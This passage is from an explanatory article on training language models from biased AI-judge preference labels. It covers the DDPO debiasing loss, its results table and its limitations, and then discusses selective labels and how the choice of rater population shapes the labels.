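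Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their method, DDPO, starts from the DPO loss on AI labels and subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, measured on pairs that have both kinds of label:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the answers that people judged and those in the AI-labelled data. If both answers in a pair are three times as common in the AI-labelled data as among the answers people judged, the weight is 3 × 3 = 9. People must have judged some answers of every type, or the weights become unusable.

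In most of the tests, they flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for people. The first row gives win rates against the starting model, and the others against reference answers.

| Task | All labels mixed together | DDPO | Reliable labels throughout |
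|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovers most of the loss, but the comparison doesn't include training on the reliable 20% of labels alone. By the earlier formula, 1,000 such labels mixed at full weight are as useful as about 130 clean ones, while dropping the doubtful 800 leaves 200. Skipping the doubtful labels may therefore provide part of DDPO's advantage over the mixture. The last row is the most informative because random flips are an easier problem than a judge's systematic preferences.

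The correction has a weakness in long training runs. Only pairs on which the judge and the person disagree contribute to it. For these pairs, the difference between the two losses equals the score gap $d$, so the push towards the human choice stays the same however large the gap becomes, whereas an ordinary DPO loss pushes less as the gap grows. A flexible model could therefore keep widening the gap on a few disputed pairs, and the ordinary loss on AI labels would pull too weakly to stop it.

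Xia and colleagues also propose DIPO, which estimates preferences directly and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. It beat naive mixing on all three tasks, but an existing method without the correction scored slightly higher on summaries.

### What no correction recovers

If the developer kept no cases of some kind, inverse-probability weighting would have to divide by zero. The model's behavior on that kind then depends on what it learned from other cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common with human decisions, because some cases seem so clear to people that they always make the decision that hides the outcome. If every loan officer denies a certain type of application, for example, nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid. The remedy is to send a small random share of every kind of case to a supervisor,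 even the unpromising ones. This works only if some supervisor can judge those cases. If no available person or program can check a proof, an audit would produce another doubtful verdict.

When a skipped case is contested, an audit can't fill the gap by finding the right answer. More raters can measure the split precisely, and weighting can make a panel resemble a larger population, but the result depends on which population is chosen. If 70% of the developer's raters hold a view that 45% of users share, weighting the raters to match users changes which side has the majority, and weighting them to match the general public might change it back. The data can't determine which group's views the model should follow.
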